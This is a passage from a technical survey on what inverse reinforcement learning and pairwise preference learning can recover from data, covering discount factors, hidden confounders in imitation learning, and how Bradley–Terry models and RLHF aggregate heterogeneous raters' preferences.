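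With two experts in the toy domain, every pair of unequal discount factors fit the experts' behavior, each with its own unique reward. The researchers then tested these rewards in 100 new environments with different transition probabilities and discount factors. About 40% of the rewards had an error above 0.5, which means policies trained on them lost more than half of the achievable value on average.

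Yao and colleagues conclude from the results with three experts that enough experts can make both the reward and the discount factors identifiable. Rawat and Rust cite the paper for the stronger claim that experts with different horizons identify both. The evidence is weaker than this claim suggests, because a test that requires an exact fit at each grid point can miss solutions between the points.

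In the toy domain, such solutions exist. The experts' choices matter only in the start state, so three experts provide six log-odds for six unknowns, namely three discount factors and three rewards (four states, less the constant). Although the counts match, the start state's reward trades off against the discount factors. An expert that fails to leave the start state loses something immediately and, because its next attempt may also fail, something later. A lower reward for the start state increases the immediate loss, and a lower discount factor offsets this by giving the later loss less weight.

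Suppose the noise scale is 1 and the final state gives a reward of 10 in every period. Experts with true discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 then behave exactly like experts with factors of about 0.2002, 0.4012 and 0.8536 for whom the start state's reward is −0.16 instead of 0. None of the three alternative factors is on the grid. A fourth expert would not remove the ambiguity, because a suitable change in that expert's discount factor would offset the same change in reward.

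The algorithms put the experts in the right order in all three domains but usually missed the true discount factors. In the toy domain, MPMCE-IRL estimated factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 as 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. In the cliff domain, it estimated 0, 0.2 and 0.52 as 0, 0.31 and 0.55. Across the three domains, one of its nine estimates was exact and the other eight were too high, probably because its score favours long horizons.

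| Average error in new environments | Toy | Near or far reward | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPLP-IRL | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.0 |
| MPMCE-IRL | 0.21 | 0.040 | 0.0 |

So a reward can transfer well even if the discount factors are inaccurate. The one large error was in the toy domain, where MPMCE-IRL got the reward of the start state wrong, which trades off against the discount factors. The simple extension of linear programming did about as badly there, with an error of 0.213.

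### Exclusion restrictions

Economists have worked on this problem mostly with one type of decision-maker at a time. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that, given suitable rewards, any discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1 can explain any observed choices, even if the learner knows the reward of an anchor action. Abbring and Daljord report in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) that researchers therefore usually fix the factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, or choose a formula for the reward that happens to determine it.

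A better-founded option is to use an *exclusion restriction*, something that changes an expert's future prospects but not the immediate reward. Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their annual spending was between \$275 and \$2,510, and then the full cost up to \$5,726. Filling a prescription brings the same immediate reward at two levels of spending within the 25% range. A patient who ignores the future would therefore behave the same at both, while one who looks ahead would cut back when close to the \$2,510 threshold. The size of the difference is evidence about the discount factor.

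To turn this into an equation, let action 0 be the anchor, with a reward of zero, and let action $a$ have the same reward in states $x$ and $y$. Write $T_a(x)$ for the row of next-state probabilities after action $a$ in state $x$, $T_0$ for the whole matrix under the anchor, and $m$ for the column of values $-\log \pi(0 \mid s)$. Then

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(0 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(a \mid y)}{\pi(0 \mid y)} = \gamma \big[T_a(x) - T_0(x) - T_a(y) + T_0(y)\big] (I - \gamma T_0)^{-1} m.$$

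The rewards have dropped out, and $\gamma$ is the only unknown. The left side is the difference in behaviour between the two states. The right side is how much the expert cares about the future, multiplied by how much the future differs between the states.

Many applied papers assume that such a restriction determines the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord show that it need not, because the second part of the product also depends on $\gamma$. In their example with three states, 0.34 and 0.95 both solve the equation. With 0.34 the expert cares little about a large difference, and with 0.95 the expert cares a lot about a small one. Abbring and Daljord also prove that, under mild conditions, there are only finitely many solutions if we exclude values arbitrarily close to 1.

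The solution is unique in some common problems. For example, replacing a bus's engine resets the bus's condition, so if the depot replaces the engine next month, today's decision doesn't affect the bus's condition after that. This makes the right side a simple multiple of $\gamma$. In other problems a second exclusion restriction can help, because the true discount factor must solve both equations, while a false one may solve only one. If the equations have no common solution, the assumptions are wrong.

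If several experts share a reward, the learner could solve the equation for each expert and keep only the combinations of discount factors that imply the same reward for everyone. The nurses' table lacks this kind of outside information. Every row uses a different immediate reward for choosing West, and the data don't determine which is right.

The method still depends on the anchor and on the softmax rule. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang on the case where the distribution of the private shocks behind that rule is unknown. With almost no restrictions on the shocks, every discount factor fits the data.

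Another approach is to assume that the reward follows a known formula with unknown parameters. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) contrasts Abbring and Daljord's finding with a 2018 result by Komarova and colleagues, who show that under this assumption the parameters and the discount factor are generically identifiable without any exclusion restriction. However, the estimates are only reliable if the formula is accurate.

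### Horizons that are not a single number

All of this assumes *exponential discounting*, in which each period of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier identifiability results for inverse reinforcement learning, including those of Cao and colleagues, share this assumption. Many people are instead *present-biased*, meaning they put extra weight on the present compared with any later time. A common model of this bias has two unknowns, a factor $\delta$ applied for each period of delay and a factor $\beta$ applied once to every reward after the present.

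*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two exclusion restrictions to obtain two equations. In a three-period problem, second-period choices depend on the future only through $\beta\delta$, the weight on the last period. First-period choices provide the other equation.

A person's planning horizon can also change from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train several policies on the same reward. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and estimates the value of everything after that. A separate network learns how to mix the policies in each state. They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

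Their method predicted 64.7% of held-out actions in the first task and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method with an unlimited horizon. Holding the mix fixed within each episode gave 61.7% and 67.5%, so letting the horizon vary with the state helped. Plain imitation without a reward predicted better than all of these, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

Nobody knows these participants' true horizons, so better prediction does not show that the method found them. Kim and colleagues looked for indirect support in questionnaires. People whose inferred horizon varied less tended to be more anxious, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant once they controlled for task scores. On the highway, the inferred change in horizon near another car also differed considerably between training runs on the same data, with a reproducibility of only 0.17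 to 0.28.

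## Private information that experts act on

Suppose every doctor on a ward wants to cure the patient, and only one of two antibiotics will work. The doctor learns which one from a lab test. The dataset records the drug given each day and whether the fever fell, but not the test result. This hidden result changes which action serves the shared objective, whereas a planning horizon changes how much an expert cares about the future.

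A learner that ignores private information the experts acted on can get the objective wrong. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A suits the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B suits everyone else. Doctors always choose correctly, but nobody records blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may then infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

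Most research on this problem tries to get a machine to act as well as the expert, which is a more modest aim than recovering the reward. This is called *imitation learning*. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, trains a program to predict the expert's next action from the recorded data and then lets the program act on its predictions. A *hidden confounder* is a hidden fact that affects both the expert's action and what happens afterwards.

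### A program that repeats its first action

If each of two antibiotics is right for half the patients, and the doctor gives the right one every day for ten days, then half the records show drug A ten times and half show drug B ten times. A cloning program trained on the pooled records learns that the first drug is A half the time and that every later drug is the same as the one before, so it predicts every dose after the first perfectly.

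When the program treats a patient itself, it has no test result, so it picks the first drug at random. It then gives that drug for the other nine days, even if the fever never falls, so half its patients get the wrong drug throughout. Collecting more records would not help, because the doctors in them never switch drugs.

A learner can also infer the wrong reward from the records. If the learner lets the reward depend on yesterday's drug, it can explain all the records by assuming that doctors have no preference between the drugs but strongly dislike switching.

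*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) calls this behaviour *latching* and cites earlier reports of self-driving systems that kept repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command.

### Observing an action and choosing it

When a doctor gives drug A, this is evidence that the test favoured A, because the test influenced the choice, whereas a program that gives A after a coin toss provides no evidence about the test. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, attribute latching to a failure to make this distinction, which they call *self-delusion*.

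Let $c$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens next. Someone who watches an expert should update on both the action and the outcome:

$$P(c \mid a, o) \propto P(c)\, P(a \mid c)\, P(o \mid c, a).$$

Someone who chose the action without knowing $c$ should update only on the outcome:

$$P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(c)\, P(o \mid c, a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the action came from outside the expert's usual way of deciding, so it carries no information about $c$.

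For example, suppose that doctors give the right drug on 90% of days, and that fever falls on 75% of days with the right drug and 25% with the wrong one. The program gives A on the first day and the fever does not fall. This outcome is three times as likely if B is the right drug, so the probability that A is right should drop from 50% to 25%. But a program that treats its own choice as a doctor's choice also multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine. The odds become 3 to 1, so the program assigns A a 75% probability of being right even though the fever did not fall. Each further failed dose of A triples the odds again.

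A cloning program that learns to predict the doctor's next action from the full history will make predictions that follow the first formula, even if it never does this calculation explicitly. That formula is correct for doctors but wrong for the program itself. The resulting policy is the *conditional policy*. The *interventional policy* uses the second formula instead, then acts as the expert would, given its beliefs about $c$.

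More reliable doctors can be harder to imitate. In this example, the conditional policy eventually corrects itself if doctors are right on fewer than 75% of days, because the evidence from fevers then outweighs the false evidence from its own choices. If they are right more often, it can stay on the wrong drug forever. Swamy and colleagues found similarly sharp transitions in simulations with five options and 2,000 steps. In the failing cases, the conditional policy picked an option at random and repeated it, so it was right one time in five. The interventional policy matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

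Swamy and colleagues also prove that a program can match the expert's average reward over a long episode if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the program can recover from early mistakes. The guarantee covers programs that learn from the consequences of their own actions, either by practising in the environment or by asking the expert what to do in the situations they reach, as the DAgger algorithm does. In one test, a simulated animal had to run at a speed that only the expert knew. Access to the last few steps made the cloning program perform worse on average but did not have this effect on DAgger.

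Recordings alone are not enough in general. If the program picks B where the record shows A, the record does not include what would have happened after B. Another record that starts with B may come from a patient with a different test result. Ortega and colleagues note that this problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of events, so the learner has to make assumptions about the hidden fact.

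The same argument applies to language models, whose earlier words are also actions. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos instead, and then says cheeseburgers again. They expect the error to be small when the conversation reveals most of what the model needs to know.

### When copying is enough

A program can sometimes do as well as the experts it copies without seeing the facts they act on. If two drugs are equally good and doctors give whichever one the pharmacy has in stock, a program that can't see the stock will get equally good results by giving each drug as often as the doctors do. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) work out exactly when such copying matches the experts' results.

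Drone footage of motorway traffic does not show the brake lights that drivers see and respond to. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple version of this problem. The car in front brakes half the time, and the driver behind accelerates only when it does not brake, so the driver always keeps the right distance. A program that cannot see the brake lights and copies only how often the driver accelerates will accelerate at random half the time, and will keep the right distance only half the time.

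Zhang and colleagues start from a *causal diagram*, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. They call the expert's performance *imitable* if the learner can compute, from the recorded data, a policy that gives the same distribution of rewards as the expert's in every model that fits the diagram. For a single decision, the test has two steps:

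1. Delete all the arrows that leave the action.
2. Look for a set $Z$ of recorded variables, all available to the program when it acts, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.

If such a set exists, the program should copy the expert's action probabilities given $Z$. If none exists, the diagram does not guarantee that any policy will match the expert. The motorway example fails the test because the brake light affects both the driver's action and the reward, and nothing in the footage blocks the path through it. In the pharmacy example, stock affects the choice of drug but has no other effect on the patient, so no path remains after the first step.

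Including every recorded variable in $Z$ can be a mistake. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, describe a robot in a maze with a compass. The compass reading depends on the robot's orientation, which only the expert knows, and on the wind, which also affects the robot's progress. The compass affects nothing, but its reading is correlated with the expert's turns. A program that relies on this correlation will steer into walls when the wind changes. The test excludes the compass because using it would open a previously blocked path between the action and the reward.

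Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim's *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) applies the test to a series of decisions, starting with the last and working backwards. At each step, it assumes that the program, not the expert, will make all the later decisions. A decision can then fail the test on its own without ruling out imitation, provided that later decisions cancel its effect. For example, if a doctor chose the first dose using a hidden fact, the program might get that dose wrong. This would not matter if only the final dose affected the patient and the program could choose it from recorded facts that the first dose had not changed.

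Kumor and colleagues also show that the program does not always need the same information as the expert. In one example, a driver reacts to car horns, which the dataset leaves out. The program can work out when a horn would sound from cameras that show the cars in front, behind and to the side. Without the side camera, no policy does better than chance.

In all these cases, the learner recovers a policy, not a reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the data do not include the reward, the learner cannot determine how well any policy would do, even when it can find one that matches the expert. In another of their examples, the learner can predict the results of every policy, but no policy matches the expert.

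Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. In the motorway example, suppose the footage records the distance between the cars, and the learner knows that keeping the right distance is good. The distance is always right in the data, whether or not the driver accelerated, so the learner concludes that any policy will keep it right. If the learner then always accelerates, it will keep the right distance half the time. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a stricter version of the test, which allows the learner to predict the results of its own policies. The learner then looks for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every reward in an assumed family. Such a policy can even beat the expert if the family is narrow enough, but this method does not identify the true reward.

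All of this requires someone to draw the correct diagram. Even then, choosing the right variables is not enough in long tasks, because small errors add up. Tagor and colleagues found that cloning with the right variables reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze, 71% in a large one and 31% in a maze with a robot that was harder to control. Their methods, which train the learner in the environment and use only a sliding window of recent variables, averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across all tasks. Methods that ignored the confounding almost never succeeded.

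The two-antibiotic example also fails the test, since the program can't know which drug to give on the first day. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues, who require only a good average over a long episode. Because the right drug stays the same, the program can make mistakes for a few days and then do as well as the doctor. If the right drug changed at random every day, yesterday's fever would not help the program choose today's drug, and the mistakes would continue.

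### Inferring the hidden fact from its effects

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) shows that under strong assumptions a learner can find the interventional policy from recordings alone. From each demonstration, the learner estimates how the environment responded to each action and how the expert behaved. In a new episode, it gives more weight to demonstrations whose estimated responses match what has happened so far, and ignores how well its own actions match the expert's. It then follows the weighted average of the experts' policies.

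The proof assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout each episode. It also assumes infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, each of which contains every combination of state and action infinitely often. Doctors who always give the right antibiotic violate this last assumption, because their records never include a patient's response to the wrong one. If they gave the wrong drug on 10% of days, long enough records would include those responses.

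The practical version replaces these missing observations with exploration. The learner acts in the environment without access to the hidden fact, and an encoder is trained by variational inference, as in PEMIRL, to infer the fact from how the environment responds. Because the learner's actions cannot depend on the hidden fact, training does not push the encoder to treat them as evidence of it. The learner then runs the encoder on the expert's demonstrations and trains a policy to copy the expert, given the inferred fact.

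In a simulation with five options, this method closely matched the true interventional policy, while ordinary cloning closely matched the conditional one. Vuorio and colleagues also tried three control tasks, including a lunar lander whose engine controls were sometimes swapped. Their method did as well as DAgger in two of the tasks and nearly as well in the third, without asking the expert anything. GAIL, an inverse reinforcement learning method that should work in theory, beat cloning only on the lunar lander.

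The method recovers the expert's policy for each inferred value of the hidden fact, but it does not recover the reward or assume that the expert is maximising one. It also relies on exploration, which is a serious limitation in medicine, where a program could hardly try antibiotics on patients to learn how they respond.

### Facts the expert sees and noise that nobody sees

Some hidden influences on an action are unknown even to the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of an airline where experts set profit margins on tickets. The experts know about seasonal demand and upcoming events, which the dataset leaves out. The final price also includes changes in operating costs, which the experts do not know when they set the margin. A program should use whatever it can infer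 about demand, but should not copy the effect of costs as if it were part of the experts' policy.

The recorded action is

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, c_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $c_t$ is what only the expert sees, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with an average of zero. Unlike the test result, $c_t$ can change during an episode. If high costs last for two weeks, high prices will follow high prices, and a cloning program will mistake this for the experts' policy.

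Shao and colleagues assume that the noise has a limited memory, so that noise from $k$ or more steps ago is unrelated to the noise now. Let $h_t$ be the recorded history up to the present state. They look for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \,\big|\, h_{t-k}\big] = 0.$$

The older history $h_{t-k}$ can help predict today's price through the experts' policy, but not through today's noise. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*. It weakens as $k$ grows, because older history is less predictive of the present. In simulated ticket pricing, the method came closest to the expert, but with $k = 20$ it did little better than a method that ignored the experts' private knowledge.

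The learner recovers a policy that depends on the history, but not the reward, the hidden facts, or $\pi_E$ itself. Shao and colleagues bound the loss in reward by the square of the episode's length times the sum of two terms. The first depends on the fitting error and the weakness of the instrument. The second measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history does not reveal, and more data cannot reduce it.

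The method also does not prevent latching. Its target is the expert's average action given the whole history. That history includes past actions, which in the demonstrations are the expert's own. With two antibiotics, reliable doctors and no noise, the target is again to repeat the first drug.

Shao and colleagues say that the memory length $k$ generally cannot be verified from data, and that their method is unsuitable for some settings, especially healthcare, where confounding is typically not additive. Without the additive assumption, a learner can only bound the effect of the recorded state on the expert's action.

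### How much missing information would explain the data

Benac and colleagues ask a different question. If we assume that the experts acted almost optimally, how much information must be missing from the records? Their method is called Minimum-Perturbation Inverse Reinforcement Learning. (Its abbreviation, MP-IRL, also refers to an unrelated method for planning horizons.) It gives each episode $n$ its own adjustment to a shared reward $\bar r$:

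$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

Here $x$ is the recorded state, and $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ is close to 1 when $x$ is near the point $\mu_k$ and close to 0 when it is far away. The number $z_{n,k,a}$ therefore raises or lowers the reward for action $a$ mainly when $x$ is near $\mu_k$.

The first phase fits $\bar r$ by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with every $z$ set to zero. The second phase freezes $\bar r$ and looks for small adjustments that make each episode's actions likely. The measure of missing information is the sum of the absolute values of an episode's adjustments, averaged over episodes.

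Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation and chemotherapy, and on records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, hidden facts determined whether to turn left or right.

| Task and what the learner sees | Actions matched before | Actions matched after | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
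| Navigation, two choices that depend on one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two choices that depend on separate facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy, all but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy, time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
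| Intensive care, time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

(For navigation, the percentages cover only the places where the hidden facts matter.)

The size of the adjustment behaves as a measure of missing information should. Two choices that depend on the same hidden fact require no larger an adjustment than one choice does, while choices that depend on two separate hidden facts require one more than twice as large. In intensive care, adding weakly predictive variables hardly changed the size of the adjustment, but adding all the recorded variables cut it by more than half.

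The improvement in matched actions is weaker evidence because the method fits each episode's adjustments to the same actions it is then tested on. In the intensive-care data, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers (30 regions times four possible treatments) but an average of about 59 hourly decisions. A penalty keeps most of these numbers small, but a model this flexible could also fit doctors' errors or differences in their aims.

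The sizes of the adjustments are useful for comparing datasets or sets of variables under the same settings. They have no absolute meaning, since they depend on the regions and on how random the model assumes the experts to be. They are also not strictly lower bounds, because the second phase cannot change the shared reward $\bar r$, and a different one might need smaller adjustments.

For the same reason, the method does not recover the shared objective. With blood pressure missing, $\bar r$ would still favour treatment B for everyone, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The adjustments would show that some patients' treatment depended on something outside the records, but would not identify it as blood pressure.

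## What anonymous pooled comparisons reveal

When the data are anonymous judgements instead of demonstrations, each judgement has its own context $z$ from the context distribution $G$. In the notation of Siththaranjan and colleagues, $u(a,z)$ is the utility of answer $a$ in context $z$, and the shared objective is the whole function $u$. A random rater then prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim G}\big[\Lambda\big(u(a,z) - u(b,z)\big)\big].$$

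This is the *win rate* of $a$ against $b$. In each comparison of the two, $a$ wins independently with this probability, so the win rate is all the data can reveal about the pair.

The learner usually needs the *average utility* $\bar u(a) = \mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$, because the chatbot will also have to answer people without knowing their context. But the answer with the higher win rate can have the lower average utility.

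In an invented example, raters compare two answers to a question about a painkiller. Answer A is brief, and answer B adds a warning about blood thinners. All the raters want readers to be safe and well informed, but they picture different readers. In 70% of contexts the reader takes no blood thinners and A is better by 1, because it is shorter. In the other 30% the reader does take them and A is worse by 4. The win rate of A is

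$$0.7\,\Lambda(1) + 0.3\,\Lambda(-4) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.517,$$

so A wins 51.7% of comparisons. But $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$, so B is better on average by 0.5. A uniform population in which everyone prefers A by 0.07 would also give a win rate of 51.7%. No number of anonymous comparisons of A and B can tell these two populations apart, although B is the better answer in one and A in the other.

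This again happens because the logistic curve flattens. In the 30% of contexts where the warning matters, A already loses 98% of the time, so making the danger ten times worse would hardly change the win rate. Symmetric contexts, like the leanings for long and short answers, only shrink the estimate, but lopsided ones can also change its sign.

### A fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks by Borda count

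With more than two answers, the learner has a win rate for each pair and usually fits one Bradley–Terry score $\hat u(a)$ per answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, an old voting rule. The Borda count of an answer is its average win rate against all the answers:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c} p(a,c),$$

where $M$ is the number of answers and $p(a,a)$ counts as one half. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

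The proof is short. At the maximum of the likelihood, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that each answer's predicted wins match its observed wins:

$$\sum_{c} \Lambda\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c} p(a,c) = M \cdot \mathrm{BC}(a).$$

The left side is an increasing function of $\hat u(a)$, and it is the same function for every answer. So one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. (A standard penalty on large scores adds another increasing term on the left and leaves the ranking as it was.)

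The following votes come from a counterexample in the same paper, in which raters always choose the answer with the higher utility in their context.

| | A | B | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility in 60% of contexts | 10 | 3 | 2 | A, then B, then C |
| Utility in 30% of contexts | 0 | 3 | 2 | B, then C, then A |
| Utility in 10% of contexts | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, then B, then A |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | |
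| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 | |

A has by far the highest average utility and beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B beats C by 90% to 10%. The best-fitting scores are about 0.15 for B, 0 for A and −1.03 for C. They imply that B beats A 54% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%. Raising A's score would correct this but worsen another error, because the model already overstates how often A beats C (74% instead of 60%).

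When raters make no random errors, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile across contexts, with all the answers ranked by utility within each context. A's utility of 10 therefore counts for no more than a utility of 4 would, since either puts A first.

### When one Bradley–Terry model fits a mixed population

The three win rates in the table do not fit any Bradley–Terry model. If they did, the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C would equal the odds of A against C. The product is $1.5 \times 9 = 13.5$, but the odds of A against C are 1.5.

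Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general condition. Pooled comparisons fit a Bradley–Terry model if and only if there is a positive number $h(a)$ for each answer such that, for every pair that raters compare,

$$\frac{p(a,b)}{p(b,a)} = \frac{h(a)}{h(b)}.$$

Win rates always fit a Bradley–Terry model if, for each prompt, the winning answer is drawn from one distribution, $p_+$, and the losing answer is drawn independently from another, $p_-$. The score of an answer $a$ is then $\log\big(p_+(a)/p_-(a)\big)$. Conversely, any win rates that fit a Bradley–Terry model can be produced this way. The two answers are not independent when, for example, someone writes the better one by editing the worse one.

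These conditions concern only the pooled win rates, so a good fit isn't evidence that the raters agree. With only two answers, a Bradley–Terry model always fits. It fits the painkiller data perfectly, even though the wrong answer's score is 0.07 higher.

If the condition fails, the scores converge on the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win rates, with more weight on pairs that raters compare more often. In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of win rates so that no Bradley–Terry model fitted them but the closest model stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learner recovered the scores about equally well in both cases, but its predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered data and 2.8 for the original. A learner can check real data for a gap between predicted and observed win rates. A large gap would show that one set of scores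 is not enough, while a small gap would leave open whether the scores track average utility.

### Average utility is not learnable

Could a cleverer method than Bradley–Terry recover the average utilities from the same data? Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that none can. They divide raters into types with different reward functions, which here play the part of contexts. Their premises are that

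- there are at least two answers and two types,
- the probability of preferring one answer to another is a continuous function of the difference in reward,
- the data contain nothing about who made each judgement, and
- the method must work for all reward functions, with a number of comparisons that may depend on the average rewards but not on how they vary between raters.

Under these premises, no method can guarantee to rank answers by average reward with a success rate that beats chance by any fixed margin.

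One of their proofs keeps the average preference fixed while concentrating it in fewer raters. If every rater prefers B by 0.5, B wins 62% of comparisons. If 99% of raters are indifferent and the other 1% prefer B by 50, the average is still 0.5, but B wins only 50.5% of the time. If one rater in 10,000 prefers B by 5,000 and the rest are indifferent, B wins 50.005% of the time, and it would take about 400 million comparisons for that lead to equal two standard errors. The preference can be concentrated further without limit, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough for every such population. The painkiller example is worse, because even unlimited data from Bradley–Terry raters favour the wrong answer.

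One reason to aim for an average is that comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, which may differ between types. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives the same ranking whatever these constants are. A rule that favors the worst-off type, for instance, can give a different ranking when the constants change.

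The result does not apply if raters give numerical scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a least-squares fit to the utilities converges on the average utility. But scoring requires all raters to use the same scale, and many people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score them.

### What a little information about the raters adds

Shirali and colleagues work mainly with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. With unlimited data, DPO also ranks answers by Borda count, relative to how often the original model gives them. A second judgement from the same rater allows an approximate correction, because pairs of judgements give information about how much raters differ. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* examines how many repeats a full solution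 needs.

Suppose instead that all types are equally common and the learner can show every pair of answers to a panel with one member of each type. If the learner keeps only the unanimous verdicts, the odds of a verdict for A over B are the product of the members' individual odds. The log-odds are therefore the sum of the members' utility differences, and dividing by the size of the panel gives exactly the average utility difference, which is the learner's target.

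This is correct but wastes almost all the data. For the painkiller answers, a panel of ten would have seven members who prefer A by 1 and three who prefer B by 4. The sum is −5, so unanimous verdicts favour B by about 148 to 1, but only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct loss function that converges on the best policy must ignore every panel whose members disagree. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average them, which uses all the data but means training and storing many models.

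The researchers tested the unanimity method on a language model, Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types who liked long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. This comparison favors the unanimity method because the researchers redrew the simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed. A real learner would also have to collect all the votes that were discarded.

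### How much utility the learner can lose

The dilution proof works only if preferences can be arbitrarily strong. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how bad the outcome can be when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with log-odds $\beta\,(u(a) - u(b))$. A larger $\beta$ means more consistent raters. If a rater picks a worthless answer (utility 0) over a perfect one (utility 1) 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

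The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio between the highest possible average utility and the average utility that the method achieves with unlimited data. If each rater makes only one comparison and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 2.34 for $\beta = 4.6$.

Suppose that 18.7% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With $\beta = 4.6$, every win rate is then 50%, so the data don't show which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187, against 0.081 for each of the others. A learner that picks at random from a long list will almost certainly miss it and lose a factor of 2.3 in average utility. In general, the bound is the slope of the logistic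 curve at zero divided by its average slope between zero and the largest possible gap in utility. In this example, the weakest preferences affect the win rate 2.34 times as much per unit of utility as the strongest.

Borda count does worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, and their lower bound exceeds the limit. For $\beta = 4.6$, the two bounds are about 5.5 and 3.1. A rule called *maximal lotteries* achieves the optimal 2.34. It chooses answers at random, with probabilities such that no other mixture of answers would beat it more than half the time. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains language models on the same principle.

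The difference grows when the developer also requires the trained chatbot to stay close to the original model, as is usual in RLHF. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose one excellent answer appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the original model almost never gives it. The chatbot then has to choose among the other answers, whose scores depend mainly on how often they beat the excellent one. That may be a poor guide to which of them is better. If some pairs come up together more often than independent draws would produce, the distortion of RLHF has no limit. Gölz and colleagues see a risk of this in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

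All these ratios depend on where utility is zero, which comparisons cannot reveal. With $\beta = 4$, the painkiller example has utility gaps of 0.25 and 1. In the contexts without blood thinners, A and B could have utilities of 0.25 and 0, or 1 and 0.75. Choosing A over B reduces average utility by a factor of 1.7 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, although the raters behave the same way in both.

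### Distributional preference learning

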